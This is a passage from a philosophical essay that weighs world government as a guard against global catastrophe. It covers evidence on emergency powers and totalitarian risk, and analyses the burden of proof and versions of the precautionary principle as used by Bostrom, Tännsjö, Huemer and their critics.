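The 25 per cent figure covers every way the number of countries could fall to one, including conquest by a dictator, so it may not be a fair estimate for a government that began as a democracy. Caplan would probably reply that this makes little difference, because he expects any world government to begin democratically. When Bostrom suggested to him that a technological breakthrough might let one country or bloc subdue the rest, Caplan thought it highly implausible that anyone could keep such a breakthrough to themselves for long enough.

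The estimates also leave out a good deal of harm, such as a tyranny that lasts only 300 years, or an ordinary dictatorship that jails its critics but does not try to remake human nature. Caplan notes that ordinary dictatorships have been much more durable than totalitarian ones. An ordinary world dictatorship would be less terrible than a totalitarian one, but probably more likely.

In a 2008 Econlib post, Caplan warns that a world government founded to prevent other disasters might well lead to totalitarianism, which he considers a greater threat. He thinks the danger grows whenever a large movement believes that only great sacrifices can avert a grave threat to the world. He accepts that if humanity really is doomed without decisive action, a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil. But he thinks people have often overrated the problems that seemed to call for such action.

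### Do emergency powers outlast emergencies?

No world government has ever been founded in an emergency, but many national governments have taken extra powers during one. In *Autocratization by Decree*, Lührmann and Rooney (2020) studied sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democracies were 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. If a democracy normally had a 2 per cent chance of beginning to erode in a given year, a 75 per cent increase would raise it to 3.5 per cent.

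The two political scientists explain an earlier version of the work in *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (Good Authority, 2019). They identified 54 cases in which a democracy eroded substantially or broke down, using country ratings from V-Dem, a research institute that draws on more than 3,000 experts. They compared periods with and without a declared emergency, allowing for differences in economic development, inequality and other factors. Where an emergency coincided with a substantial decline, the democracy eventually collapsed in 86 per cent of cases.

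This does not show that the emergencies caused the decline. A president who already intends to weaken parliament has a reason to declare an emergency, and a war or an attempted coup can damage a democracy whatever powers the government takes. Lührmann and Rooney recognised this problem in the first version of their paper, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), where they compared an emergency to a fever, which can be a symptom of a serious illness and also make it worse. They estimated the increase at 59 per cent in that version, so its exact size is uncertain too.

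In *Returning to the Status Quo Ante?* (2024), the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt studied recovery more directly. They measured how quickly countries returned to their earlier levels of civil liberties and institutional quality after 850 emergencies around the world. A fair share recovered very rapidly, but others took a very long time, and some may never have recovered in practice. Recovery was slower in countries whose constitutions gave the executive more power during an emergency. This too is a correlation, and countries that write generous emergency powers into their constitutions may differ in other ways, but one would expect it if extra powers were hard to take back.

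Governments do not always obey constitutional limits. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, classified 115 of 853 emergency declarations as unlawful, or about 13 per cent. Autocracies were more likely than democracies to break their own rules. Emergencies were also more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them, perhaps partly because a stricter rule gives a government one more way to break the law.

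The pattern was different during the Covid-19 pandemic. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026), in *Covid and the Constitution*, found that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely among democracies. Governments were also more likely to act unlawfully where the rule of law was better or emergency provisions were more permissive. A good legal record therefore did not guarantee that a government would stay within the law when it faced a frightening and unfamiliar threat. The catastrophe argument requires people to trust a government in that situation.

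The Israel Democracy Institute's *Summary* of a study of five countries gives examples of how temporary powers can become permanent. After a failed coup in 2016, Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, governed under a state of emergency for two years. During that time the country adopted a new constitution that allowed him to keep ruling by decree after the emergency ended. From 2015, Hungary under Viktor Orbán had successive emergencies over migration, the pandemic and the war in Ukraine. The government often used the powers for purposes unrelated to the crisis. The researchers chose these countries because their democracies had declined, so the cases don't show how often temporary powers become permanent.

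South Korea, one of the five, is a more encouraging case. When President Yoon Suk-yeol declared martial law in December 2024, crowds and parliamentary staff resisted, some of the security forces hesitated, and the attempt failed overnight. Yoon lost office, and the country's democracy survived without foreign military intervention.

Evidence of this kind applies only partly to a world state. Every country that recovered had other countries around it, which traded with it, criticised it and gave its citizens something to compare it with. *Will governments use pandemic emergency orders to expand their powers indefinitely?*, from Good Authority, mentions independent watchdogs and expiry dates as two things that help end emergency powers. Many watchdogs work from abroad, where the government they criticise cannot close them down, but under a world government they would all be within its reach.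 Recovery might therefore be slower and less common than in single states.

Advocates also want a world government to be permanent, while a state of emergency is supposed to end. Countries can lift emergency restrictions when a flood recedes, but the danger that somebody will invent a terrible weapon never goes away. If that danger justifies a world government's powers, the government may never have to give them back.

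On the other hand, a world government might be harder to capture than a national one. James Madison argued in 1787 that a large republic contains so many different interests that a single faction is unlikely to win a majority. No party has support across India, Nigeria, Brazil and China the way Orbán's party had across Hungary. This fits Koenig-Archibugi's estimate that a world democracy would be about as durable as an average national one. But Madison's argument is about elections, and a variety of interests would give little protection against a faction that takes control of the army or the surveillance system.

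### Could it increase the danger it was founded to reduce?

A world government that became oppressive might also fail to prevent catastrophe. Ćirković argues that totalitarian rule itself creates people who want to destroy civilisation, which he calls the Ye Wenjie effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. During China's Cultural Revolution, Ye, a young astrophysicist, watches Red Guards beat her father to death. The authorities brand her a traitor and send her to a labour brigade. Years later she picks up a message from another planet warning her not to reply. By then she despises humanity, so she answers and invites the aliens to invade.

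If Ćirković is right, a harsh government provokes attacks, so it has to stop more of them just to keep the risk from rising. Suppose its police stop nine out of ten attempts to destroy civilisation, but its cruelty makes such attempts ten times as common. On average, as many attempts get through as before. He therefore wants governments to treat preventing totalitarianism, whether in one country or worldwide, as a way of reducing the risk from dangerous technology.

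A novel can show how a person might come to want to destroy civilisation, but not how many people do. Even the fictional evidence is mixed, since Ye's main collaborator in the same book is an American billionaire motivated by radical environmentalism. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo underground in 1995, grew up in a peaceful democracy. Ćirković claims only that totalitarianism accounts for a significant fraction of the people who would destroy civilisation, which seems plausible, but he doesn't estimate the fraction.

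Tabarrok argues more broadly that a global surveillance state would probably increase the total risk of catastrophe. It could protect humanity only by staying in power, so it would have to crush dissent even if its rulers sincerely wanted to protect people. It would also have a motive to suppress harmless inventions, because new industries create new rivals for power. It would want nuclear weapons and other dangerous technologies for itself, to control rebellious regions. And if its rulers cared mainly about their own group, they could let disasters happen to everyone else and still benefit. Tabarrok notes that governments have often failed at much easier tasks, such as ending wasteful farm subsidies, because small groups with a lot to gain outmanoeuvre a public that hardly notices the cost.

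Bostrom's threshold for a global catastrophe, about 1.2 billion deaths today, is more than eighteen times the toll that Caplan gives for Maoist China, but a world government would rule many more people than Mao did. About a quarter of Cambodia's population died in some three years of Khmer Rouge rule, and a quarter of today's world population is two billion. Mass killing by a world government could therefore be a global catastrophe, although only the very worst regimes have killed on that scale in proportion to their population.

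Tabarrok's argument is most persuasive against the state he has in mind, which watches everybody and controls all dangerous research. A federation with powers over nuclear weapons and little else would have less need to suppress dissent and fewer means of doing so. He also doesn't estimate how much danger the state he describes would remove, so he shows that it would add risks but not that the total would rise. One reader objected that extreme powers might be necessary only until humanity had better defences. Tabarrok answered that this assumes a reliable way of taking the powers back. The record of national emergencies suggests that countries often do take such powers back, but not reliably enough to justify taking that risk with the whole world.

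### The harm that separate states do

Advocates of world government can accept most of these dangers and answer that a world of separate states has its own. Tännsjö expects a world government with a monopoly of armed force to keep the peace between countries, the way well-ordered states keep it within their borders. That would protect people from conquest, which has spread much of the worst oppression. Even Caplan says that the Nazis directed most of their atrocities at the people of countries they had occupied. War also helps extremists win power. The Bolsheviks took over Russia during the First World War, after three years of fighting had discredited its previous governments.

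Rivalry between states can even keep tyrannies going. In George Orwell's *1984*, three totalitarian empires fight an endless war, and each uses it to keep its people loyal and afraid. Caplan takes this possibility seriously because if every country were totalitarian, none would make the others look bad. A handful of rival states might then lock in tyranny almost as firmly as a world government. A free country might also have to copy a harsher rival to survive. If conscripting or watching everyone gave one state a military advantage, the others might feel forced to follow, and none could safely stop on its own. A world government could forbid the practice everywhere.

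Other countries do not always help the victims of a bad government either. In 1939 Cuba, the United States and Canada all refused entry to more than 900 passengers on the *St. Louis*, most of them Jews fleeing Germany, and the ship returned to Europe. European states competed with one another for centuries, but this did little for the people they colonised. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Kant, who valued the independence of states, condemned what European traders and governments had done in America, Africa and India. Competition gives governments a reason to treat well the people they might lose, but much less reason to care about those who cannot leave or fight back.

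The writer Robert Wright, whom Caplan quotes, thinks the loss of freedom would be small. He asks whether people would rather risk having an inspector search their freezer for anthrax or dying in a biological attack. Caplan calls this best-case thinking, since a government with the power to send inspectors might also use it for other purposes. But assuming that every world government would become totalitarian is equally one-sided. On Caplan's own figures, a world with one country would have a 75 per cent chance of avoiding a totalitarian regime that lasts a thousand years.

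A limited federation, whose centre controlled only a few weapons, could reduce the danger further. It would preserve many ways of life, and people could move elsewhere as long as the centre couldn't order every member to close its borders or hand over exiles. Opponents of a corrupt central government would also have a base from which to organise.

The difficulty is deciding which weapons the members should keep. A member with its own army can resist a tyrannical centre, but it can also defy a lawful one or attack its neighbours. If some members kept nuclear weapons, the danger that led people to found the federation would remain. If only the centre had them, the members would have to rely on its soldiers to disobey unlawful orders.

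## What a burden of proof is and where it falls

Because there is so little direct evidence about world government, a decision for or against one may depend on who has to prove what, and how conclusively. The idea of a burden of proof comes from the courts, where the phrase refers to more than one duty.

### Evidence, persuasion and the standard of proof

Suppose a prosecutor charges a man with murder. The prosecutor must first produce enough evidence that a reasonable jury could convict, which lawyers call the burden of production. Otherwise, the judge ends the trial and the man never has to present a defense. A prosecutor who meets this burden must still convince the jury, which is the burden of persuasion. If the jurors remain unsure, they should acquit.

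The two duties can fall on different sides. In England, a defendant who claims self-defence only has to point to some evidence of it, such as a witness who saw the dead man draw a knife. The prosecutor then has to persuade the jury that it was not self-defence.

The standard of proof is how much evidence is enough. A criminal jury should convict only if the case leaves no reasonable doubt, while in most civil trials the claimant wins if the claim is more likely than not. Suppose the dead man's family also sues the defendant, and both juries think it 80 per cent likely that the defendant killed him unlawfully. The civil jury should find for the family, but the criminal jury should acquit. The accuser has the burden of persuasion in both trials, but the standard is higher in the criminal one.

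In debates about world government, people can easily confuse having evidence with having enough of it. The false missile alarm of 1983, for example, is evidence of a danger, but to judge whether it should persuade anyone to give up national independence, people must first decide how sure they need to be.

### How a burden passes back and forth

Outside the courts, no judge assigns the burden of proof. Richard Whately, an English theologian who wrote a textbook of rhetoric in 1828, thought that it usually falls on whoever attacks what is already in place. He called the defender's advantage a presumption, and said that a debater who fails to use it is like soldiers who leave a strong fortress to fight in the open. He applied this to existing institutions. He thought many of them could be improved, but that "a change is not a good in itself", so whoever demands one should give a reason.

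On Whately's view, the presumption favours independent states, because they exist and a world government does not. This presumption determines who has to argue their case first. It is not evidence that existing institutions are probably good, or that a world of separate states is safe. It can also change sides, because it favours whatever is already established. Whately thought that the first Christians had the burden of proof, and that by his own time it had passed to those who denied Christianity. If the atomic scientists had got their world authority in 1946, his rule would now put the burden on anyone who wanted to break it up.

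In a discussion, the burden of producing the next piece of evidence can shift at every turn. Suppose an advocate says that treaties cannot stop states from making biological weapons, and a sceptic asks why. The advocate mentions the Soviet programme, which secretly broke a treaty. The sceptic must now reply or concede, and points out that the treaty had no inspectors. The advocate must then explain why inspectors would not have been enough. The burden of persuasion stays with the advocate throughout, because the advocate wants the sceptic to accept something new.

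In *Burden of Proof*, the philosopher Walton connects burden of proof to several traditional fallacies. One is the argument from ignorance, which treats a claim as true because nobody has disproved it. Examples are "Nobody has shown that treaties will be enough, so we need a world government" and "Nobody has shown that a world government would stay free, so it would become a tyranny." Courts do something similar when they acquit for lack of evidence, but an acquittal only means that the prosecutor failed to prove guilt. Walton also lists begging the question, which is assuming what one was supposed to prove.

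Scholars disagree about how far the legal model fits ordinary argument. Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The Burden of Proof and Its Role in Argumentation*, point out that a court must make a practical decision, whereas a discussion often aims only to make people more or less confident of something, so it may not matter whether their confidence passes a particular threshold. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) defends a model based on the law, arguing that lawyers have long practical experience of such problems, but accepts that everyday argument differs in some ways.

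Both situations arise with world government. In a seminar, someone can raise their estimate of the risk of nuclear war from 5 to 8 per cent without having to decide anything. A parliament voting on whether to join a world state has to choose yes or no, so it needs a threshold.

### How likely is likely enough?

Decision theory, the study of rational choice, offers a way to set the threshold. Suppose a government must decide whether to act on a hypothesis that has probability *p*. If the hypothesis is true, acting turns out better than not acting by an amount *B*. If it is false, acting turns out worse by an amount *C*. The expected gain from acting is then

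*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*.

The government should act when this is more than zero, which means when *pB* is greater than *C* − *pC*. Adding *pC* to both sides gives *p*(*B* + *C*) > *C*, and therefore

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

The threshold is 10 per cent if *C* is 1 and *B* is 9, and 90 per cent if those values are swapped. When the two errors are equally bad, it is 50 per cent, the usual standard in civil cases. The formula also helps to explain why criminal courts require stronger proof. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a jury should convict only when guilt is more than about 91 per cent likely.

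The size of a threat affects only part of this calculation. Suppose a disaster would do 10 units of harm, and a precaution would certainly prevent it but do 1 unit of harm itself. If the disaster is coming, the precaution prevents 10 units of harm and does 1, so *B* is 9. If it is not coming, the precaution still does 1 unit of harm, so *C* is 1. That gives the threshold of 10 per cent. If the disaster would do 100 units of harm, *B* rises to 99 and the threshold falls to 1 per cent. But if the expected harm from the precaution against this larger disaster is 50 units, perhaps because it might lead to oppression, *B* and *C* are both 50 and the threshold is 50 per cent.

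The precaution may also fail. If it costs 50 and has only an even chance of preventing the disaster, it saves 50 on average when the disaster is coming, which equals its cost. *B* is then zero, so even certainty that the disaster was coming would not favour acting. An advocate who says that such a terrible threat needs hardly any proof is assuming that the remedy costs little and works.

The same reasoning appears in the philosophy of science as the argument from inductive risk. As Steel explains it in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the decision to accept a hypothesis depends partly on a value judgment about how serious each kind of error would be. Critics of the argument reply that accepting a hypothesis is not the same as acting on it. That reply may work for a physicist who only wants to know what is true, but founding a world government is plainly an action.

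Regulators would rather restrict a safe chemical than permit a poisonous one. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, toxicologists usually divide the dose that seems acceptable in animals by 100 before setting a limit for people. More generally, the philosopher Hans Jonas recommended paying more attention to pessimistic forecasts than to optimistic ones. The bioethicists John Harris and Søren Holm objected that systematically discounting the evidence on one side distorts people's beliefs over time.

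It is better to estimate the probability of a disaster from the evidence alone and let the stakes lower the threshold for acting. Otherwise the stakes can count twice. Suppose the evidence makes a disaster 5 per cent likely and the threshold, given the harm from acting needlessly and from failing to act, is 10 per cent. An official who doubles the estimate to be on the safe side will act, although the threshold already reflects how bad the disaster would be.

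### The presumption against coercion

The formula does not determine who has to supply the evidence, or who should prevail when nobody can put a number on *p*. People fall back on presumptions, and two of these conflict when a government wants to prevent a catastrophe.

Liberal philosophers hold that anyone who would coerce others must justify doing so. Joel Feinberg wrote in *Harm to Others* (1984) that "liberty should be the norm". Gerald Gaus developed a stricter version, in which people do not have to justify to others actions that do not interfere with them, and a coercive law is legitimate only if everyone it binds has sufficient reason to accept it.

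Gaus's condition is that a law must be better, by each person's own standards, than having no law on the subject. A world government would bind eight billion people who disagree about religion, property and much else, yet hardly any of them would have a good reason to refuse it if the only alternative really were a nuclear war. Many would have a good reason if a treaty would also prevent the war.

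Whately's presumption protects existing states because they exist, while the liberal presumption of Feinberg and Gaus gives them no special protection. A liberal can ask states to justify conscripting people, turning migrants back at the border and keeping weapons that could kill millions of foreigners who never agreed to the risk. So the advocate of world government may fairly reply that coercion is already widespread, but that does not justify new coercion. Someone who wants to give a world police force the power to enter any laboratory has to explain why, even if national police forces already have too much power.

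Preventing harm to others is the standard liberal justification for coercion. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers usually add that the harm must be unchosen by those who suffer it, severe enough and probable enough, and that the measures must be proportionate to it. Some have defended precaution as an extension of this principle to harms whose probability nobody can estimate. A liberal could therefore accept drastic action against an uncertain catastrophe, but would want its proponent to justify it.

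### The presumption against ruin

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that permit or require action against a possible serious harm before anyone has proved that the harm is real. Its supporters often cite cases such as asbestos, where governments waited for proof that it caused lung disease and then acted too late to prevent much of the damage.

The mildest versions of the precautionary principle barely address the burden of proof. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein finds weak versions of this kind quite sensible. They don't specify what anyone should do.

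The Science and Environmental Health Network's 1998 *Wingspread Statement*, drawn up by about 35 scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists, goes further. It calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens human health or the environment, even if nobody has fully established cause and effect. It places the burden of proof on the activity's proponent rather than the public. It also calls for an open and democratic process that examines every alternative, "including no action".

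Proponents of an activity have to show to some standard that it is safe, instead of waiting for others to show that it is harmful. They need not prove it with certainty, since that requirement would stop nearly everything. Placing the burden on them can also produce better information, because a company that may sell a chemical until someone proves it dangerous has a reason not to study it too closely. Alessandra Arcuri, a legal scholar, therefore suggests sharing the burden, so that regulators have to give some evidence of a serious danger and companies have to supply what they know.

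In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) propose a stricter rule for fewer cases. They reserve it for ruin, meaning irreversible harm that spreads through a whole system, such as human extinction. If someone suspects that an action carries such a risk, its proponents must show with near-certainty that it is safe. Taleb and colleagues apply the rule to genetically modified crops, which they think could spread without limit, but not to small amounts of nuclear power, because an accident at one plant would do only local damage.

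One reason Taleb and colleagues give is that small risks add up. An action with a one in 10,000 chance of causing ruin may look reasonable. But a society that takes such a risk 10,000 times has a 63 per cent chance of ruin, and if it does so 50,000 times, the chance is over 99 per cent. They conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of ruin as though it were inevitable. That goes too far, because the chance of ruin stays at one in 10,000 unless people keep taking such risks.

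Their other reason is that ruin lasts forever, so its harm is in effect infinite. Multiplying an infinite harm by any probability above zero still gives infinity, which no finite benefit can outweigh. In the formula, the threshold falls to zero when *B* is infinite and *C* is finite. But if the remedy might also cause ruin, *C* is infinite as well, and infinity divided by infinity is undefined. Treating the harm as infinite therefore works only when at least one option carries no risk of ruin.

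The conflict with the liberal presumption is clearest when a laboratory wants to study a dangerous germ. The liberal presumption requires an official who wants to close the laboratory to show that the work is dangerous, whereas the *Wingspread Statement* requires the laboratory to show that it is safe. If neither can do so, the laboratory stays open under the liberal presumption and closes under the *Wingspread Statement*.

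In the debate over world government, where the burden falls depends on which activity is being judged. Keeping thousands of nuclear weapons could devastate civilisation, so under the precautionary presumption nuclear states must justify it. If they can't, they should stop or make their arsenals safer, but someone would still have to show that a world government is the way to achieve this. Founding a world government could also end in ruin, through a war over its creation or through permanent tyranny, so its founders must justify it too. Nobody bears the burden for an asteroid, because it isn't something anyone proposed.

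Taleb and colleagues would probably be wary of a world government, though they do not discuss one. They warn that acting to prevent even a real threat of ruin "may introduce new systemic risks". They prefer to remove the source of the danger or put up barriers that stop damage from spreading. Dismantling nuclear weapons would fit this advice. A single authority over all countries would be large and untried, and it would remove the barriers that now keep one government's mistakes from reaching everyone.

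### When the remedy might be the catastrophe

In a 2002 paper, the philosopher Neil Manson showed the problem with a precautionary principle that is too easy to trigger. Turner and Hartzell (2004) explain his argument clearly in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*. Manson says every version of the principle has three parts. The damage condition is the harm that an activity might cause, the knowledge condition is how much people must know about the link between the activity and the harm, and the remedy is what they should do. Filling in these parts differently produces different principles.

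Manson objects to a version he calls the catastrophe principle. Its damage condition is a catastrophe, and its knowledge condition is only that, for all anyone knows, the activity might cause one. He compares it to Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that people should believe in God because the possible penalty for unbelief is eternal suffering. Critics of the wager reply that, for all anyone knows, God punishes people who believe out of self-interest and rewards those who follow the evidence. The mere possibility of eternal suffering is therefore a reason against believing as well as a reason for it.

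The catastrophe principle has the same problem, since any precaution might itself be catastrophic. A world of separate states might destroy itself in a nuclear war, so the principle requires founding a world government. But a world government might start such a war or become a tyranny that nobody can end, so the principle also forbids founding one. Doing nothing leaves the first danger in place, so the principle forbids every option.

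Sunstein makes a similar objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle in general. Regulating and not regulating both create risks, so a rule against taking risks forbids both. He thinks people overlook this because they tend to concentrate on one danger at a time. Someone who has just read about nuclear winter, for example, sees the risk of keeping separate states but may miss the risk of giving one government all the power, which is easier to see after reading about Stalin.

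The philosopher Per Sandin defends the precautionary principle against the charge that it contradicts itself by arguing that a precaution is only against a particular danger. In his example, a surgeon prescribes antibiotics to prevent an infection, and the possibility of breeding resistant bacteria is not at issue. Steel replies that there is no good reason to leave a plausible and serious side effect out of the decision. Judging a world government only by whether it prevents nuclear war would be just as arbitrary.

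### Raising the threshold

A more common fix is to require that the danger be plausible, not just possible. This rules out fanciful objections, such as the idea that a world government might offend watching aliens, who would then destroy the Earth.

Steel points out that a plausibility threshold is not enough by itself, because the harm from a precaution may meet it too. World government is such a precaution. Totalitarian regimes have existed and civil wars are common, so a permanent tyranny or a nuclear civil war is at least as easy to explain as some of the inventions in Bostrom's urn. If both the inventions and these harms are plausible, the precautionary principle still both recommends and forbids world government.

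Turner and Hartzell observe that people wanted the principle for cases in which the science is uncertain, and that raising the threshold of evidence further would make it cover fewer of those cases. They also see a tension between acting in ignorance and choosing an effective remedy, since it is hard to know what will prevent a harm without understanding its causes. Advocates of world government who worry about unknown inventions face the same tension.

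### Preparing for the worst case

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner bases his version of the precautionary principle on maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin is too cautious as a general rule. Suppose one option yields either 7 or 6, and another yields either 15 or 5. Someone following maximin would choose the first because 6 is more than 5, even if the second would almost certainly yield 15.

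Gardiner therefore limits the rule to cases that meet four conditions adapted from Rawls: nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes; the decision-makers care little about what they might gain above the minimum that the rule guarantees; the options the rule rejects have unacceptable outcomes; and all the outcomes considered are realistic. His everyday example is buying insurance, because people can bear the premium but might not be able to bear losing an uninsured house.

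World government does not meet these conditions. The rule is attractive when the cautious option guarantees an acceptable outcome, but a world government cannot guarantee one, since its worst outcomes include permanent tyranny and a nuclear war. Steel objects more broadly that Gardiner's conditions pick out easy cases, in which a precaution requires little sacrifice and is certain to work, and many rules recommend the same choice. In his view, the conditions give little guidance when a precaution requires a large sacrifice and might fail.

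An example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson shows how much this matters. A lake seems to be dying, and the local authority could add iron acetate to it. One group of scientists thinks this would save the lake, a second thinks the lake will recover anyway, and a third thinks it will die whatever happens. The death of the lake counts as a loss of 12, and the harm the iron would do to animals that drink the water counts as a loss of 5.

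| | Iron saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Add iron** | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| **Do nothing** | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Under maximin, the better choice is to do nothing, because its worst outcome is −12, while the worst outcome of adding iron is −17. A rival rule, minimax regret, compares options by how far each could fall short of the best available choice. Adding iron could fall short by at most 5 and doing nothing by at most 7, so under this rule the better choice is to add the iron. The two rules lead to opposite choices here, though each has defenders as a version of the precautionary principle.

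If a world government might fail to prevent a catastrophe, its worst outcome is the catastrophe together with the loss of national independence, which is worse than the catastrophe alone. Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, would then count against a world government however likely it was to succeed. That seems unreasonable, since the same argument would count against any costly medicine that might not work.

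### Applying the rule to the remedy

Defenders of precaution answer Sunstein by denying that the risks on each side are usually equal. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steel examined cases that critics had cited as excessive caution and found that governments had often imposed no regulation. Where they had acted, the measures were usually mild and easy to reverse, such as a warning label on American products containing saccharin. Long delays in addressing real hazards had frequently caused serious harm. Steel concludes that people should correct for a habit of acting too late.

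This is good evidence for warning labels and limits on pollution, but much weaker evidence for a world government. Mistaken precautions did so little damage in large part because these measures are mild, whereas nobody could be confident of reversing a world government.

Sunstein himself later proposed a principle limited to catastrophic harms. This limit removes the contradiction in ordinary cases, where the danger is catastrophic and the precaution is merely expensive, but not in cases where both may be catastrophic.

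Another repair is proportionality, the idea that the severity of a precaution should match how plausible and serious the threat is. This idea is too vague to answer Manson, since a proportionate precaution might still create a comparable danger. Steel makes it more exact with two requirements. Consistency requires that the principle used to justify a precaution not also recommend against it. Efficiency requires that people prefer the less costly of the precautions that pass this test.

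Steel uses the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 to illustrate consistency. If no version of the precautionary principle can recommend a pre-emptive war in those circumstances without also recommending against it, the principle can't justify the war. The test allows some dangerous precautions, but it requires people to hold a precaution to the same standard as the threat, which the catastrophe principle fails to do.

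Steel suggests choosing a version of the principle by fixing a safety target and then finding the lowest evidential bar at which the recommendation does not contradict itself. Suppose the chance of a global catastrophe is 30 per cent without a world government, and a world government has a 5 per cent chance of causing one. If a 1 per cent chance is enough to trigger the principle, it both requires and forbids a world government. If the bar is 6 per cent, the principle still requires a world government but no longer forbids it. But if licensing laboratories and inspecting arsenals would also meet the safety target at lower cost, efficiency would favour those measures.

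Steel adds that uncertainty must not become an excuse for endless delay, so opponents of a precaution cannot defeat it just by imagining how it might go wrong. They need evidence that meets the same standard. This seems the best of the repairs, because it removes Manson's contradiction without ignoring any dangers. It also gives an advocate of world government a fair chance, since good evidence of a grave threat could outweigh the evidence that the remedy is dangerous.

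However, consistency and efficiency do not show that a precaution is worth what is given up for it. If the first figure were 7 per cent instead of 30, with the bar at 6 per cent, the principle would still recommend a world government if nothing less met the safety target. Yet even if that government removed the original danger completely, every country would have given up its independence to lower the chance of a global catastrophe by only 2 percentage points, from 7 to 5.

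## The charge that catastrophe arguments shift the burden

Critics say that catastrophe arguments often get the burden of proof backwards. Anyone who proposes a world government should have to show that it is needed, that it would work and that its benefits would outweigh its drawbacks. Critics say advocates instead treat it as the sensible default and expect doubters to prove that disaster will not come.

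Doubters who are asked to prove that the world is safe could not do so even if it were. As Tabarrok points out in *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, one ruinous invention would confirm Bostrom's hypothesis, but even a thousand harmless ones would not refute it.

However, giving a reason for world government does not by itself shift the burden. One test is what listeners should do if nobody answers the argument. The burden has shifted if they should accept a world government because nobody has refuted the case for it, but it stays with the advocate if they should count one more reason in favour and go on to consider the reasons against.

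### What Bostrom, Tännsjö and Huemer ask of doubters

Bostrom writes that it seems to him "unreasonable, given the available evidence, to be at all confident" that the vulnerable world hypothesis is false. Someone who thinks the hypothesis 40 per cent likely meets this standard without believing it. Bostrom asks for no more than that, although out of context his sentence sounds like a demand that doubters disprove the hypothesis.

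He also says he will say "almost nothing" about the possible drawbacks of stronger policing and global governance, partly because people already know and appreciate them. He warns readers not to take his silence as a sign that the objections are weak. He later lists some of them. Despots could use better surveillance to protect themselves from rebellion, and people who know that everything they say is on record might become timid and conventional. A world government in the grip of a bad ideology might never let anyone try an alternative. Since he claims only a pro tanto reason, his argument would give readers one more point to consider but would not settle the question, even if nobody replied to it.

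Another remark comes closer to shifting the burden. An optimist might say that governments would have got rid of nuclear weapons if the danger had been greater. Bostrom answers that this is "rather shaky ground on which to rest the fate of civilization". This makes the optimist look like a gambler, but relying on an untried world authority is also a gamble, so the remark does not favour either side.

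Tännsjö uses stronger language in *Global Democracy and the Resort to Despotism*, where he calls it "obscene" to refuse global democracy on principle. But this charge applies to fewer people than it seems to. Someone who doubts that a world government would work, or who thinks a treaty would work as well and prefers to keep national independence, is not refusing it on principle. The charge is fair only if nothing else would work, and Tännsjö openly bases his case on the assumption that a world government, "and it only, can save humanity".

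Tännsjö does argue for that assumption, but he holds the alternatives to a stricter standard than his own plan. In 2010 Frank Biermann and Ingrid Boas proposed an international protocol, with its own funding, to protect and resettle climate refugees. Tännsjö thinks it naïve to expect such steps to be enough, because national leaders will be reluctant to accept the burdens. But his own plan needs some of the same leaders to stand by while their ambassadors on the Security Council seize power over them. He calls this "very realistic", provided that a popular movement demands action. He does shift the burden of proof here, because he treats leaders' possible reluctance as a reason to reject the protocol but not the coup.

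Huemer left the last of his options blank, and his request, "Someone please fill in (d) for me," seems sincere. *Mike Huemer on The Case for Tyranny* reports that in 2021 he called Bostrom's hypothesis "the strongest argument for a strong state", but the strongest argument for a view can still fail. He has not treated the blank as settling the matter. In a July 2026 essay on the blog of Huemer and Fileva (2026), he discusses how an anarchist society could avoid conquest by foreign governments.

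A reader who takes Huemer's list as a proof still shifts the burden, because the list seems to assume that one of the options must be acceptable. Huemer told a commenter who considered states themselves dangerous, "We need a solution to all the existential risks!" The commenter replied that there might not be a good solution, and that a strong state might be worse than nothing. The commenter is right. A doctor who cannot cure a disease should not prescribe a dangerous drug just because nobody has suggested a better one.

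Huemer's arithmetic can mislead in the same way, by making it seem that people must act on any suspicion of danger that nobody can rule out. He supposes that humanity lasts another million years, with eight billion people alive at a time and lives of 80 years, which gives 100 trillion future lives. A decision with a one in a million chance of causing extinction would then mean losing 100 million lives on average. The same would be true of universal surveillance if it had a one in a million chance of leading to extinction. High stakes are a reason to estimate both risks carefully, but they do not determine which side has to prove its case.

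### Looking for harms as hard as for benefits

Robin Hanson thinks catastrophe arguments can mislead even when nobody asks the doubters for proof. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he disputes Bostrom's justification for saying so little about the drawbacks of more government. He argues that a vast literature describes both the advantages and the problems, but Bostrom extends only the advantages into the distant future. Hanson doesn't object to looking for unnoticed benefits, but he wants an equal search for unnoticed harms.

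Suppose that strong global governance has ten undiscovered benefits and ten undiscovered harms, all equally important. Researchers who look only for benefits and find six will report that the case for it has improved by six. Researchers who look equally hard for both will, on average, find as many harms as benefits and report no change in the balance. The six benefits the first group found are real, but anyone who relies on that group's findings alone will be too favourable to world government.

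Bostrom could answer that people have been writing about the dangers of a universal state since Kant, so its critics have had more time to make their case. That is fair for the old dangers, but the new technologies that create reasons for a world government may also create new ways for it to go wrong. One example, which Kant could not have foreseen, is Caplan's worry that brain scans could identify disloyal officials.

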